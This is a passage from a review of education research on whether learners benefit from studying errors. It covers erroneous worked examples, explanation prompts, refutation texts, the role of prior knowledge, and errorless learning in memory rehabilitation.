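The effects in the poster also varied widely, from −1.80 to 4.66 with an average of 0.43, and 41 of the 185 were negative. Clerjuste and colleagues estimated that about 94% of this variation came from real differences between the studies rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to the effect of any particular lesson. Like Keith and Frese, the team included unpublished work, such as dissertations, in its search to avoid inflating the average.

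Some of the individual studies are also weak. One randomly assigned 81 eighth-graders to different kinds of algebra example. The What Works Clearinghouse, which reviews education research for the US government, accepted it only with reservations because so many students had dropped out of the study (*Support for Struggling Students in Algebra*, 2026).

Correct examples may also do better partly because of what the tests measured. Richey and colleagues cite several experiments in which erroneous examples improved students' understanding of concepts, or their performance on quite different problems, but not on problems like those in the lesson. In Almy Education's *Using Worked Examples*, Arlene Vinion Dubiel suspects that most studies in the mathematics meta-analysis tested only whether students could carry out a procedure. Such tests would favour students who had studied correct examples,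 because those examples show the procedure directly.

### Does it help to explain the error?

The two meta-analyses seem to contradict each other on whether explanation helps. Alemdag and colleagues found that erroneous examples helped more when the lesson explained the error or prompted learners to explain it. Barbieri and colleagues found that worked examples helped less when they came with self-explanation prompts.

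One difference is that learners in most of the mathematics studies had to explain correct steps. A pupil who sees a correct solution already has the method, and explaining each step in writing takes time and attention that she could use for applying it. An unexplained error is much less informative than a correct solution, and can leave the pupil with a new false rule, such as that shorter decimals are larger.

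Who does the explaining also matters. Alemdag and colleagues counted both explanations in the teaching materials and prompts for students to explain, whereas Barbieri and colleagues' result concerns only prompts. A prompt works only if the learner can answer it. According to Learning and the Brain's *Using “Worked Examples” in Mathematics Instruction*, Barbieri and colleagues suspect that many students gave poor explanations, some of which repeated their misconceptions. They cite a study in which students who knew little about earthquakes had to explain what causes them. The students explained badly and learned less.

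The decimal lessons avoided this problem. Pupils chose their explanations from a list, and the program made them try again until they chose the right one, although they could reach it by guessing. When pupils answer an open question such as "Why is this step wrong?", they can give a false explanation and move on unless a teacher reads the answers.

The disagreement may also come from how the studies were designed. Researchers who use erroneous examples usually ask learners to explain the errors, so the prompts and the incorrect examples probably often appeared together in the mathematics studies. If incorrect examples were less effective for some other reason, the prompts would look harmful because they were used with incorrect examples. The prompts could also have made the incorrect examples look worse. With so few articles on incorrect examples, these possibilities are hard to separate.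 Vinion Dubiel adds that the articles in the meta-analysis gave little detail about the prompts, which makes it hard to tell good prompts from bad ones.

Comparisons within a single study avoid some of these problems. In *Erroneous examples* (2014), students in several grades learned fractions through a website. Some solved problems, some studied erroneous examples without help, and some studied them with help finding and correcting the errors.

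- Sixth-graders who had help became better at monitoring their own thinking.
- Seventh-graders gained nothing from erroneous examples.
- Ninth- and tenth-graders who had help improved in both skill and understanding.

Students therefore benefited when they had help, but not in every grade. The help went beyond explanation by showing them where the error was and how to correct it.

*Wrong answers, right learning*, from the University of Maine at Presque Isle, summarises a review by Dieterich, Rumann and Rodemer of 40 studies in mathematics, medicine and science. The review found that erroneous examples can improve learning, but that the benefit depends strongly on support such as prompts and feedback. One exception is an experiment by Heitzmann and colleagues, cited by Richey and colleagues, on training teachers to diagnose problems. According to its title, self-explanation prompts hindered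 learning from examples with errors.

The evidence best supports the conclusion that teachers who show pupils an error should make sure they learn why it is wrong, either by telling them or by asking a question and checking the answer. It does not support adding explanation prompts to every example. It fits the idea that explanations matter more for wrong steps than for right ones, but both meta-analyses compared studies that differed in many other ways. To test the idea properly, researchers would have to randomly assign learners to correct or erroneous examples, each with or without an explanation.

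### Are one's own errors more useful?

Keith and Frese's average effect for error management training is 0.44 standard deviations, about three times the 0.136 for erroneous examples. We cannot conclude from this difference that making an error oneself adds 0.3 standard deviations.

The two kinds of study are hard to compare, mainly because their comparison groups did different things. In most studies of error management training, the comparison group followed step-by-step instructions and made few errors. In studies of erroneous examples, the comparison group often solved problems, so its members made errors of their own and in many cases had them corrected. The figure of 0.136 therefore includes some comparisons between learning from other people's errors and learning from one's own. If people learn a great deal from their own errors, the comparison groups in these studies will do well,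 and erroneous examples will appear to add little.

Error management training also combines errors with free exploration and encouragement. When the comparison group explored too, the effect was only 0.19. Neither that figure nor 0.44 is comparable with 0.136, partly because a standard deviation among adults learning to use software may not represent the same amount of learning as one among 12-year-olds comparing decimals.

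Direct comparisons are more informative, but their results are mixed. In Wong's third experiment, students learned more by making deliberate errors than by correcting errors that other students had made. In Kapur's experiment, students also learned more from their own wrong solutions than from other people's, although Richey and colleagues report that studying someone else's failed attempt still worked better than starting with the teacher's explanation. In the decimal lessons, by contrast, pupils who studied a fictional pupil's errors did slightly better after a week than pupils who solved the problems themselves.

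Richey and colleagues point to a difference that may explain this. Kapur's students were meeting a concept for the first time and reliably got it wrong, so they all had their own errors to learn from. The pupils in the decimal lessons were practising a subject they had already been taught. A pupil who solves a problem correctly may learn about a possible mistake only by seeing someone else make it.

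## Does it help to have the error marked and set beside the correct answer?

Marking an error seems to help mainly the learners who would not have noticed it. Studies that set an error beside a correct solution have had mixed results, and the largest experiment found no benefit. The most consistent gains come from texts that pair a common mistake with a statement that it is false and an explanation of what is true. None of this research shows that marking an error helps much by itself.

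A teacher can mark an error as wrong, set it beside a correct answer, or show exactly where the reasoning fails, for instance by underlining "because it has more digits" in the sentence about 0.25 and 0.7. To isolate the effect of one of these aids, researchers have to give two groups the same wrong solution and vary only that aid.

Knowing where the error is matters more in longer work. A pupil who solves an equation in six lines may make one mistake in the third line, then do the remaining steps correctly with the wrong number. If she knows only that the answer is wrong, she has to search for the mistake, and she may change a line that was right.

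### Does it help to show where the error is?

Cornelia Große and Alexander Renkl (2007) tested this in *Finding and fixing errors in worked examples*. Their participants learned to solve probability problems from worked examples. Some saw only correct solutions, others saw a mix of correct and incorrect ones, and others saw the mix with the errors highlighted. Some people in each group also had to explain the solutions in writing.

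The results depended on what people already knew. Those with good prior knowledge did better on unfamiliar kinds of problem if they had studied some incorrect solutions. Highlighting the errors made no clear difference to them, presumably because they could find the errors themselves. People with little prior knowledge did better with highlighting than without it, but they did best when they studied only correct solutions. A second experiment again found that incorrect solutions helped only those with good prior knowledge.

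*Investigating how errors should be flagged and worked examples structured* (Manson and Ayres, 2019) isolated the effect of showing where an error is even more strictly, using pupils' own mistakes. Australian eighth-graders took a test on linear equations and got their papers back the next day. Beside each problem a pupil had got wrong, the researchers had printed a full correct solution and a similar problem to solve. On some papers, they had also put a red cross at the end of every wrong line. Only wrong answers came with a solution, so all the pupils could tell which answers were wrong, and the crosses added only the location of the errors.

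The pupils then took a second test, and the crosses did not raise their scores on the kinds of problem that each pupil had previously got partly right. Pupils without crosses averaged 6.87 marks and pupils with crosses 5.31, after adjustment for their earlier scores. The difference is not statistically significant, and with only 12 pupils in each group, the experiment could have reliably detected only a very large effect, of about 1.2 standard deviations. It therefore cannot rule out a useful benefit from the crosses, but it does suggest that pupils can manage without them when they have a full correct solution to check their work against.

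How much of the correct solution pupils see may matter more. In an earlier experiment by Manson and Ayres, 27 pupils received the whole solution beside each wrong answer, while 27 others received only the correct version of each line they had got wrong. For example, a pupil in the second group who had turned 5*x* − 8 = 27 into 5*x* = 45 would see "5*x* = 35" next to her mistake, which shows exactly where the error is. Yet on the kinds of problem they had got partly right, this group's average mark rose only from 2.39 to 2.46, while the average for pupils given whole solutions rose from 2.36 to 4.43.

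That comparison covers only about two problems per pupil. The researchers left out problems that a pupil had got entirely right or entirely wrong, because both groups had received the same feedback on those. When they counted every problem of the familiar kind, the groups did not differ significantly. Still, a whole solution could plausibly work better, because the line "5*x* = 35" shows what the pupil should have written but not the step before it, in which she adds 8 to both sides.

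### Does it help to compare wrong and right solutions?

The strongest evidence for comparison comes from the experiment in which all 74 fourth- and fifth-graders compared two examples of decimals. Durkin found that pupils who compared a wrong example with a correct one learned correct procedures and remembered key concepts better than pupils who compared two correct ones. They also talked more about correct ideas during the lesson, such as how large a decimal is. Durkin and Rittle-Johnson published an experiment of the same size and design in 2012, and other researchers often cite it as evidence that children should see errors beside correct work.

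The experiment shows that including a wrong example can make a comparison more useful. But no pupils studied the wrong and right examples separately, so we can't tell whether the comparison was necessary. Pupils might have gained just as much from learning about the misconception on one page and the correct method on the next.

Durkin's later dissertation at Vanderbilt University, *The Effectiveness of Incorrect Examples and Comparison When Learning About Decimal Magnitude* (2012), tested that possibility with 342 pupils in the same grades. One group compared wrong and correct examples. Two other groups studied examples one after the other, with one group seeing both kinds and the other seeing only correct examples. The pupils worked in pairs for about two hours and answered questions asking them to explain the examples.

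Overall, the three groups did equally well on concepts and procedures, and made misconception errors about equally often. If comparing errors with correct work were as effective as the earlier experiment suggested, the group that did so should have clearly outperformed the group that saw only correct examples. The only difference was among pupils who had rarely shown misconceptions before the lesson, where those who studied the examples one after the other learned procedures better than those who compared them. The dissertation suggests that comparing may overwhelm some pupils, but a single result in one subgroup on one measure could be due to chance.

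The later study deserves more weight because it was larger. The earlier one had 37 pupils in each group, enough to reliably detect only effects of about two thirds of a standard deviation or more, so its result may be an overestimate. The later one had about 114 in each group and could reliably detect effects of just under 0.4 standard deviations, but it could still easily have missed a benefit as small as the 0.136 average that Alemdag and colleagues found for erroneous examples.

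The lesson also failed to change pupils' strongly held beliefs. After two hours on decimals, about 36% of the pupils were still highly confident when they gave wrong answers. The dissertation recommends repeating the study with more guidance from a teacher. A pupil and partner who share a misconception may well explain it to each other and agree.

Pupils can also see wrong and right solutions in the same course without comparing them directly. In *Using example problems to improve student learning in algebra*, Booth, Lange and colleagues (2013) added examples to a computer tutor that guides pupils through equations such as 3*x* − 4 = 5. In their first experiment, pupils who explained examples as they practised understood the concepts better than pupils who only practised.

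The second experiment assigned 64 eighth-graders to study correct examples, incorrect examples or a mixture. Each group got 12 examples, scattered among the ordinary problems. The pupils knew which solutions were wrong, because the tutor asked them to explain why each one was right or wrong. In early results, pupils given the mixture correctly answered 72% of the questions on concepts, such as the meaning of the equals sign, compared with 56% for those given only correct examples. The groups did not differ in how well they solved equations. Booth and colleagues conclude that incorrect examples, alone or mixed with correct ones, may be especially good for understanding concepts.

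Each group had only 21 or 22 pupils, so that conclusion needs more support. The pupils also took the test immediately after the lessons, so the experiment does not show whether the advantage lasted. But if the result is right, a wrong example can help without a correct one beside it, at least when pupils know that it is wrong and have to explain why.

### Do pupils stop making the errors they study?

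A lesson could raise test scores without removing the misconception it addressed. Barbieri and Silla (2023), in *Evoking learning by examples through reducing misconceptions and highlighting procedures*, checked for this directly in pupils' worksheets from an experiment that Barbieri had run with Julie Booth. The 206 pupils, most of them 13 or 14 years old, came from 11 algebra classes.

The pupils were learning to solve equations such as *x*² + 8*x* − 48 = 0. One method is to find two numbers that multiply to −48 and add up to 8, in this case 12 and −4. A common mistake is to choose numbers that meet only the first condition, such as 24 and −2, which add up to 22. The researchers randomly assigned pupils to four kinds of worksheet. Three kinds showed work by a fictional pupil called Himanshu, and the last column of the table shows how much each reduced errors compared with plain problem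 solving.

| Worksheet | Solution shown | Question about it | Change in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed error | Wrong, using 24 and −2 | Why can't Himanshu use 24 and −2? | −0.275 |
| Correct explanation | Correct, using 12 and −4 | Why did Himanshu use 12 and −4? | −0.244 |
| Potential error | Correct, using 12 and −4 | Why can't Himanshu use 24 and −2 instead? | −0.187 |
| Problem solving | None | None | Comparison group |

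The numbers are standardised regression coefficients, so they can't be compared with *d*. They measure effects only on the mistakes that the examples were about, and only on the problem that followed each example. All three kinds of example reduced these mistakes significantly. Correct and incorrect examples reduced them by about the same amount, although Barbieri and Silla had expected incorrect ones to work better.

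The result is reassuring for educators who fear that pupils will copy the errors they see, but the errors in this experiment were hard to mistake for good work. Pupils read that Himanshu had chosen the wrong factors, saw which factors he had chosen, and were asked why they would not work. Pupils might respond differently to a wrong solution that is not marked as wrong.

The size of the reduction is also uncertain. Pupils solved each problem immediately after a similar example, which may have worked as a hint or as feedback. The comparison group had no examples and no systematic feedback, so a pupil with a misconception could repeat it on problem after problem. These differences probably make all three kinds of example look better than they would against ordinary teaching, but they do not explain why correct and incorrect examples did equally well.

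On the final test, pupils with any kind of example understood the features of equations better than those who had only solved problems. The fall in errors during practice accounted for part of this advantage. Only the pupils with displayed errors were also significantly better at solving equations than those who had only solved problems. But they did not differ significantly on this measure from pupils with the other two kinds of example, so the experiment does not show that wrong examples teach equation solving better than correct ones. About a quarter of the final test scores were missing, mostly for ordinary reasons such as absence.

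### Texts that refute a misconception

Outside mathematics, the usual way to combine an error with its correction is a refutation text, which states a common misconception, says it is false and gives the correct account. Schroeder and Kucera (2022), in *Refutation Text Facilitates Learning*, give an example about the peregrine falcon. The text says many people believe the bird is on the US list of endangered and threatened species, that this is not true, and that the last subspecies came off the list in 1999.

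Their meta-analysis combines 44 comparisons with 3,869 participants. In each, one group read a refutation text and another read the same general information without the refutation, usually in an ordinary textbook passage. Both groups could therefore learn the correct account, but only the first group also read the misconception and a statement that it was false.

| Studies included | Comparisons | Effect (*g*) | 95% interval |
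|---|---|---|---|
| All | 44 | 0.41 | 0.30 to 0.51 |
| Texts differ in length by less than 10% | 18 | 0.45 | 0.27 to 0.63 |
| Texts differ by 10–20% | 9 | 0.20 | −0.02 to 0.41 |
| Texts differ by 20–50% | 5 | 0.50 | 0.20 to 0.80 |
| Test on the same day | 17 | 0.39 | 0.21 to 0.57 |
| Test 8 days to a month later | 13 | 0.43 | 0.22 to 0.64 |
| Journal articles | 36 | 0.45 | 0.34 to 0.56 |
| Dissertations and theses | 6 | 0.11 | −0.13 to 0.34 |

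An effect of 0.41 would place the average reader of a refutation text at about the 66th percentile of the comparison group. Readers of the other text did better in only five of the 44 comparisons. The effect in the table was just as large when the two texts were nearly the same length, so there is little evidence that people learn more from refutation texts simply because those texts are often longer. The effect also lasted for weeks, although only two comparisons tested readers after more than a month.

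The true average is probably lower than 0.41. The dissertations found almost no effect, which suggests that some weak results never reached the journals. Schroeder and Kucera also used a statistical method that estimates how many such results are missing and fills them in, which reduced the average to 0.28. They consider the change too small to affect their conclusion, and the adjusted effect is still clearly above zero. But 0.28 may be the better figure for a teacher to expect.

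Even that is about twice the average for erroneous examples. One likely reason is that a refutation text adds the error to a correct account, while an erroneous example often replaces a correct one, so the pupil may have to work out the right method herself. Most of the mathematics research also studied schoolchildren, whereas the readers in 30 of these 44 comparisons were university students or of similar age, and 33 of the comparisons were about science. A false belief about why tides occur may be easier to correct in a paragraph than a faulty method for solving equations, which takes practice to replace.

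### Why might the contrast help?

*The effect of worked examples on student learning* (Barbieri, Booth and colleagues, 2021) draws on theories of learning from errors that Stellan Ohlsson and Robert Siegler published separately in 1996.

According to Ohlsson, people make errors because their rules are too general. A child who judges decimals by their number of digits, for example, is applying a rule about whole numbers. To improve, she has to notice that the rule has failed and find the feature of the problem that made it fail, in this case the decimal point. She can then restrict the rule to whole numbers. Marking her answer wrong helps her notice the failure, but she still has to find the feature. Setting the error beside a correct solution might make that easier.

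In Siegler's overlapping waves theory, people know several strategies for the same problem, some right and some wrong. A child comparing decimals may count digits on one question and compare tenths on the next. The strategies compete each time, and learning gradually changes how often the child uses each one. Studying an error that she knows is wrong makes her less likely to use the strategy that produced it, and studying a correct example makes her more likely to use a better one.

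Barbieri and Silla's worksheet results fit Siegler's theory well. If strategies compete, teachers can reduce errors by either weakening the wrong strategy or strengthening the right one, and both kinds of example reduced errors by about the same amount. Barbieri and Silla also cite an experiment by Heemsoth and Heinze in which sixth-graders who studied incorrect fraction examples learned more about what does not work than those who studied correct ones. The theory is also consistent with some pupils remaining confident in their errors after two hours of decimals, since it does not predict that an old strategy will disappear after one lesson.

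Schroeder and Kucera explain refutation texts similarly, using a theory of memory by Panayiota Kendeou and colleagues in which what people learn stays in memory permanently. Reading the misconception reminds readers of their old belief just as they read the correct account, so they connect the two and can later recall the correct idea over the old one. This theory gives a reason to put the error close to its correction, while Siegler's theory does not require them to be close.

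Ohlsson's theory predicts that learners who study errors will pay more attention to the features that make a step wrong, but the evidence for this is weaker. The pupils in Durkin's first experiment talked more about the size of decimals when one example was wrong. In the algebra classes, pupils who were shown errors wrote slightly more explanations about the steps of the solution, and pupils who wrote more of these explanations tended to solve equations better, but both results narrowly missed statistical significance. Große and Renkl found that errors led learners to produce some useful new kinds of explanation, but far fewer that referred to the principles of probability behind the solution.

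Neither theory predicted the result of the study of 342 pupils. Those who saw errors should have weakened their wrong strategies or restricted their faulty rules, but they made as many misconception errors as the others. Perhaps they could not work out why the examples were wrong, which would be compatible with both theories. It would also fit the finding by Alemdag and colleagues that erroneous examples help more when they come with an explanation.

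### How much does the label do?

No one yet knows how large an effect labeling an error as false has on its own. Refutation texts state a misconception, say that it is false and give the correction nearby, so their effect, whether 0.41 or 0.28, is the effect of all three together. To isolate the label's effect, researchers would need another group that read the misconception without learning that it was false. Those readers might come to believe the misconception, and the label would then look very effective only because it prevented that harm.

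Große and Renkl found that a marked error can be much better for a beginner than an unmarked one. However, studying a marked error has no proven advantage over studying a correct example alone.

How much a learner can infer from an error label also depends on the question. If a pupil has to choose between 0.25 and 0.7, a cross beside 0.25 shows her that the answer is 0.7. But if she has written that 1.9 + 0.2 = 1.11, the cross rules out only 1.11. She needs the correct answer, 2.1, and probably also the step in which nine tenths and two tenths make one whole and one tenth.

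Learners may not need to see a wrong solution. Pupils given the worksheets with potential errors read a correct solution and a question that listed the wrong factors as ones that would not work. Their errors fell too, though perhaps by a little less than those of pupils who saw the mistake written out. Barbieri and Silla suspect that thinking about an error is harder without seeing one, but the experiment was too small to establish a difference between the two groups.

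## Do beginners or experienced learners gain more from errors?

Neither group consistently gains more. In some experiments, only the stronger pupils learned more from wrong solutions than from right ones, while in others the weaker pupils gained the most. Teachers often doubt whether their lower-performing students would benefit from discussing a common misconception, even when it is shown beside a correct solution, according to evidence cited in *The effect of worked examples on student learning and error anticipation in algebra* (Barbieri, Booth and colleagues, 2021).

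### Why the theories disagree

Cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller developed in the 1980s, starts from the fact that people can keep only a few things in mind at once. Someone who knows a subject well can treat several steps as one familiar unit, but a beginner has to hold each step separately. An erroneous example requires keeping a lot in mind, because the reader has to recall the correct steps, compare them with the ones on the page, find the mismatch, work out why it is wrong and replace it. A beginner who doesn't know the correct steps can't do the first of these. The theory therefore predicts that beginners will gain less from errors than experienced learners do, and would learn more from a correct solution.

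Theories like Siegler's, in which studying an error weakens a wrong strategy, predict the opposite. Beginners should have the most to gain because they are more likely to have a wrong strategy, such as one that leads them to think 0.25 is larger than 0.7. A pupil who already compares tenths has no such strategy to weaken.

Both sides draw on the expertise reversal effect, which Slava Kalyuga and colleagues described in 2003. A teaching method that helps beginners can stop helping people who know more, or even hold them back. For instance, a beginner given a full solution to 3*x* − 4 = 5 doesn't have to search for a method. A pupil who can already solve such equations has to read steps she doesn't need, and might learn more by solving another problem. According to Wikipedia's *Expertise reversal effect*, the main recommendation is to adjust teaching as learners gain knowledge. Learning and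 the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All* describes a meta-analysis of the effect by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier and colleagues that covers 60 studies and almost 6,000 people.

However, the effect is about how much help a lesson gives, and examples containing errors vary in how much they give. When an error is unmarked, learners must find it and supply the correct method themselves, so such examples should suit experienced learners. If the teacher marks and explains the error and adds the correct solution, the example may give a beginner more help than an ordinary exercise would.

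### Fractions: only the stronger pupils gained

*The impact of incorrect examples on learning fractions* (Heemsoth and Heinze, 2014) reports a study of 195 sixth-graders who were tested before and after lessons on fractions. Some pupils reflected on incorrect examples and others on correct ones. Those given incorrect examples learned more about which methods do not work. Advanced pupils also learned more about fractions from incorrect examples, while pupils with little prior knowledge learned more from correct ones.

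Pupils' knowledge of what does not work did not explain the difference between the two lessons. This is plausible, since a pupil can know that ½ + ⅓ is not ⅖ without knowing how to get ⅚.

The experiment is good evidence on whether to replace correct examples with incorrect ones, because it compared the two directly. Its results also agree with Große and Renkl's for beginners in probability.

### Algebra and probability: the weaker pupils gained most

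An algebra trial that Christina Barbieri and Julie Booth published in 2016 suggests the opposite. Pupils in five classes were learning to solve pairs of equations with two unknowns. They completed four 20-minute worksheets over two to seven weeks. One group solved eight problems per worksheet. Two other groups solved four and studied four solutions by fictional pupils, which were all correct for one group and all incorrect for the other. The incorrect solutions had the key mistakes highlighted and came with questions about what the fictional pupil should have done instead.

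Barbieri and Silla report that the incorrect examples were particularly helpful for pupils with low prior knowledge. Barbieri and Booth suggested that the examples helped by drawing these pupils' attention to the parts of a problem where they might go wrong.

There is less sign of a benefit for the classes as a whole. The What Works Clearinghouse gives these results:

| Worksheets | Pupils assigned | Average test score |
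|---|---|---|
| Problems only | 47 | 50.34 |
| Problems and correct examples | 45 | 47.91 |
| Problems and incorrect examples | 46 | 55.27 or 48.30 |

The review lists two averages for the group given incorrect examples, without explanation. Neither differs significantly from the average for the group given only problems. If the lower average is correct, any gain among weaker pupils came with a loss among stronger ones.

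The Clearinghouse gives its highest rating, "without reservations", to the trial's comparison of incorrect examples with problems alone, because few pupils dropped out of those two groups. Its reservations about dropout apply to the group with correct examples. The rating covers the full groups, but the claim about weaker pupils rests on smaller numbers. The comparison included 81 pupils, so dividing each group into a weaker and a stronger half would leave about 20 pupils in each half. Groups of that size can reliably reveal only effects of about 0.9 standard deviations or more.

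Barbieri and Booth's later experiment with quadratic equations is the other main evidence that highlighted errors help weaker pupils. Barbieri Doherty's 2015 dissertation, *The Effects of Error Reflection and Perceived Functionality of Errors*, seems to report the same experiment, with the same four kinds of worksheet and 207 pupils, one more than the published version. Pupils in the same class tend to resemble one another, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated pupils would. In the dissertation's analysis, which allowed for this, pupils who reflected on errors learned about as much as those who solved problems or studied ordinary correct examples. The published analysis showed benefits over problem solving. Because the average result depends so much on the analysis, the finding about weaker pupils needs to be confirmed in a new experiment.

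The results of a classroom experiment on probability also favoured weaker pupils, but in an unusual sense of "weaker". The researchers randomly assigned ten American seventh-grade classes (220 pupils) to two versions of a textbook unit that lasted about four weeks. The revised version turned 22 of the 70 core practice problems into examples: seven with correct solutions, ten with partly completed ones and five with clearly marked errors. All the correct and incorrect examples, and two of the partly completed ones, came with a question asking pupils to explain them. Pupils took a test on probability and proportions, such as ratios and shares of a whole, before and after the unit.

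Pupils who used the revised textbook learned more about probability (*p* = 0.021), and the advantage was larger for those who started with a weaker grasp of proportions. The estimated benefit fell by 0.34 points for each extra point on the first proportions test. Prior knowledge of probability did not change the benefit in the same way.

A puzzle that Zhu and Gigerenzer gave to children and adults illustrates why a grasp of proportions might matter. In a village, 10 of every 100 people lie. Eight of the 10 liars have red noses, and so do 9 of the 90 honest people. If you meet a group of villagers with red noses, what share of them will lie? The correct answer is 8 out of 17, because only 17 people have red noses, but a common mistake is to answer 8 out of 100. Someone with a poor grasp of proportions may not see that the question is about those 17 people rather than all 100, and a solution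 that writes out each step shows this.

The result provides little evidence about errors on their own, since only five of the 22 new examples contained one. The link with proportions is also only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.044), and it comes from ten classes. Pupils averaged about 20% on the first probability test, so their prior knowledge of probability varied little, which made any effect of it hard to detect. The researchers also didn't measure general mathematical ability separately, and the proportions test may have partly captured it.

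### Why a general rule is unlikely

These experiments covered different subjects, and the effect of prior knowledge varies widely between lessons, even when they don't involve errors. *Domain-specific prior knowledge and learning* (Simonsmeier, Flaig and colleagues, 2021) combined 8,776 effect sizes to find out whether people who know more about a subject also learn more from lessons on it.

They distinguish this from a simpler question, whether people who know more at the start also know more at the end. That correlation was 0.534, but it reveals nothing about learning. If nobody learned anything, everyone would keep the same rank and the correlation would still be high. To measure learning, Simonsmeier and colleagues used the normalised gain, which is the improvement as a share of the improvement that was possible:

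$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\text{score after} - \text{score before}}{\text{maximum score} - \text{score before}}$$

Normalised gain is the fraction of the gap to a perfect score that a pupil closes. A pupil who goes from 80% to 90% and one who goes from 0% to 50% both have a normalised gain of one half, although the second improved by five times as many percentage points. The measure avoids penalising people who start near the top of the scale, but it can understate what beginners learn.

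The average correlation between prior knowledge and normalised gain was close to zero (−0.059), but it varied widely between studies. The 95% prediction interval, the range in which we would expect the correlation in a new study to fall, runs from −0.688 to 0.621. People who start with more knowledge pull much further ahead in some lessons, while in others the rest catch up.

Simonsmeier and colleagues found that the results formed a single, nearly bell-shaped distribution. If correct prior knowledge helped and incorrect prior knowledge hindered, the results would have formed two clusters, one positive and one negative. One explanation is that the same piece of knowledge can do both. It can direct attention to what matters and make new facts easier to remember, but it can also make people overlook a better method or apply a rule in a subject where it fails. For example, knowing that 25 is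 more than 7 is correct and useful, but it can also lead people to think that 0.25 is more than 0.7.

The meta-analysis covers lessons of all kinds and does not compare lessons with and without errors, so it cannot show which learners should study errors. But it makes a single answer for all subjects unlikely, and a handful of experiments could easily reach different results without any being wrong.

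### What a test score hides

Some of the disagreement may come from the word "expertise", which can mean general skill, knowledge of the correct method, or freedom from a particular misconception. A single test score can reflect all three, and Hofer and Reinhold point out that research on matching teaching to learners has mostly grouped people by initial test scores or level of expertise.

Suppose a teacher gives pupils ten questions like the one about 0.25 and 0.7, where the shorter decimal is always larger. She then shows them the sentence "0.25 is larger than 0.7, because it has more digits" with a cross beside it.

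| How the pupil chooses | Expected score out of 10 | What the cross adds |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the longer decimal | 0 | Her rule fails here |
| Guesses | 5 | The answer to this one question |
| Picks the shorter decimal | 10 | Nothing that challenges her rule, which is also false |
| Compares tenths | 10 | Little or nothing |

The pupil with the lowest score has the most to gain from studying this error, but only because she makes it herself. The guesser scores higher but knows no more about decimals. Two pupils have perfect scores, but one of them needs to study a different error, such as "0.3 is larger than 0.45, because it is shorter". An experiment that divided these pupils into low and high scorers could find that studying errors helps either group, depending on which errors the examples contained.

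If the benefit of studying errors depended on holding the misconception, pupils should learn most from errors that match their own. A computer-based experiment tested this with sixth-graders, who first tried to compare fractions. One group then saw the correct solution beside a wrong one of the kind they had just produced, a second group saw it beside a different kind of wrong solution, and a third saw only the correct solution. All three groups learned about equally well. In an exploratory analysis, matching the error to the pupil helped only those with an intermediate level of prior knowledge. This would make sense if pupils need both a misconception to correct and enough basic knowledge to understand the correction, but a pattern found by searching through results may not reappear in another experiment.

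A lesson can also supply the missing knowledge. In *Targeting fraction misconceptions and reducing high confidence errors in an online tutor* (2024), students with little prior knowledge did better with a combination of correct and incorrect examples than with either kind alone. Solving problems with corrective feedback worked as well as the combination. Both successful lessons gave students access to errors and to the right answers. This may also be why first-year residents did so well in the trial with head scans, despite having less general skill than their senior colleagues. A detailed explanation followed every difficult question, so they did not have to work out the correct reading alone.

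Separating the three kinds of expertise therefore reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it. It can explain why weaker pupils sometimes gain from errors that come with plenty of help. It doesn't explain why Große and Renkl's beginners did better when they studied only correct solutions than when they studied a mix of correct and incorrect ones, even with the errors highlighted. Probability may have been too new to them for misconceptions to be the main obstacle. To find out, researchers would have to measure each learner's general skill, knowledge of the method and specific mistakes before assigning the examples, and none of these experiments measured all three.

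## When do errors leave people worse off?

Errors can leave people worse off when they later remember the wrong answer but not that it was wrong. This can happen to people with amnesia who have to guess, to students who never find out which of their test answers were wrong, and to people who remember a false claim but forget the warning that came with it. This does not explain every case, because some people with poor memories learn just as well by trial and error, and some healthy people learn little from failures they know about.

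### Guessing with a damaged memory

Errorless learning is a way of teaching that prevents mistakes as far as possible, often by giving the answer before the learner can guess. It became important in treating memory problems after Alan Baddeley and Barbara Wilson published an experiment in 1994. *Memory rehabilitation* (Gopi, Wilding and Madan, 2022) describes experiments of this kind, in which people see the first letters of a word, such as "BR", and either guess the word before hearing the answer or learn at once that it is "BREAD". In Baddeley and Wilson's experiment, all 16 people with amnesia learned better without guessing. Healthy young and older adults did too, but they gained less.

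Baddeley and Wilson explained the result by distinguishing explicit from implicit memory. Explicit memory is conscious recall of an event, such as guessing "BRUSH" and hearing that it was wrong. Implicit memory works without conscious recall. For example, saying "BRUSH" once makes the word come to mind more easily later. Amnesia damages explicit memory but largely spares implicit memory, so a patient who guesses "BRUSH" becomes more likely to say it again and cannot remember that it was wrong.

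Page, Wilson and colleagues, in *What is the locus of the errorless-learning advantage?*, tested this explanation with 23 people whose memory problems came from brain damage. The patients attended two sessions about a week apart. In one, they guessed up to three times at each five-letter word before hearing the answer and writing it down. In the other, they heard and wrote down each answer straight away. They went through each list three times. When the researchers asked for the first word that came to mind, patients with severe impairments gave an average of 0.8 of the 6 correct words after guessing and 2.2 after hearing the answers straight away. Those with moderate impairments averaged 1.1 and 2.9.

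A second experiment tested whether patients could tell their own wrong guesses from the correct answers. Patients had written down only the correct answers. The researchers later read out words and asked patients whether they had written each one down.

| Word read out after the guessing session | "Yes" from patients with severe impairments | "Yes" from patients with moderate impairments |
|---|---|---|
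| Correct answer | 78% | 89% |
| The patient's own wrong guess | 50% | 76% |
| New word | 9% | 11% |

The patients easily rejected new words, so they had some memory of the session. But they often accepted their own errors as correct answers. In another task, patients rated some words for pleasantness and others for how easy they were to picture. A few minutes later, they had to say which type of rating they had given each word. Those with severe impairments were right 60% of the time, not reliably better than chance, while people without memory problems were right 91% of the time.

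Some researchers argue that errorless learning works by supporting a patient's remaining explicit memory. Page and colleagues reply that an explicit memory too vague to distinguish errors from correct answers would have the same effect as implicit memory. On both accounts, then, the practical problem is that wrong guesses come back to patients without any sign that they were wrong.

People could also learn little from these guesses. Someone who sees "WA" has no reason to prefer "WAGON" to "WATER", so learning that "WATER" is wrong does not improve the next guess. By contrast, a child who learns why 0.25 is not larger than 0.7 can apply that reason to other decimals.

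### Dementia and everyday tasks

If lost records are the problem, people with dementia should also do better without errors. *Structured relearning of activities of daily living in dementia* (Voigt-Radloff, de Werd and colleagues, 2017) tested this with 161 people in Germany who had mild to moderate dementia and lived at home. Each person chose two everyday tasks they could no longer do alone, such as making a telephone call or laying a table, and had nine hours of training.

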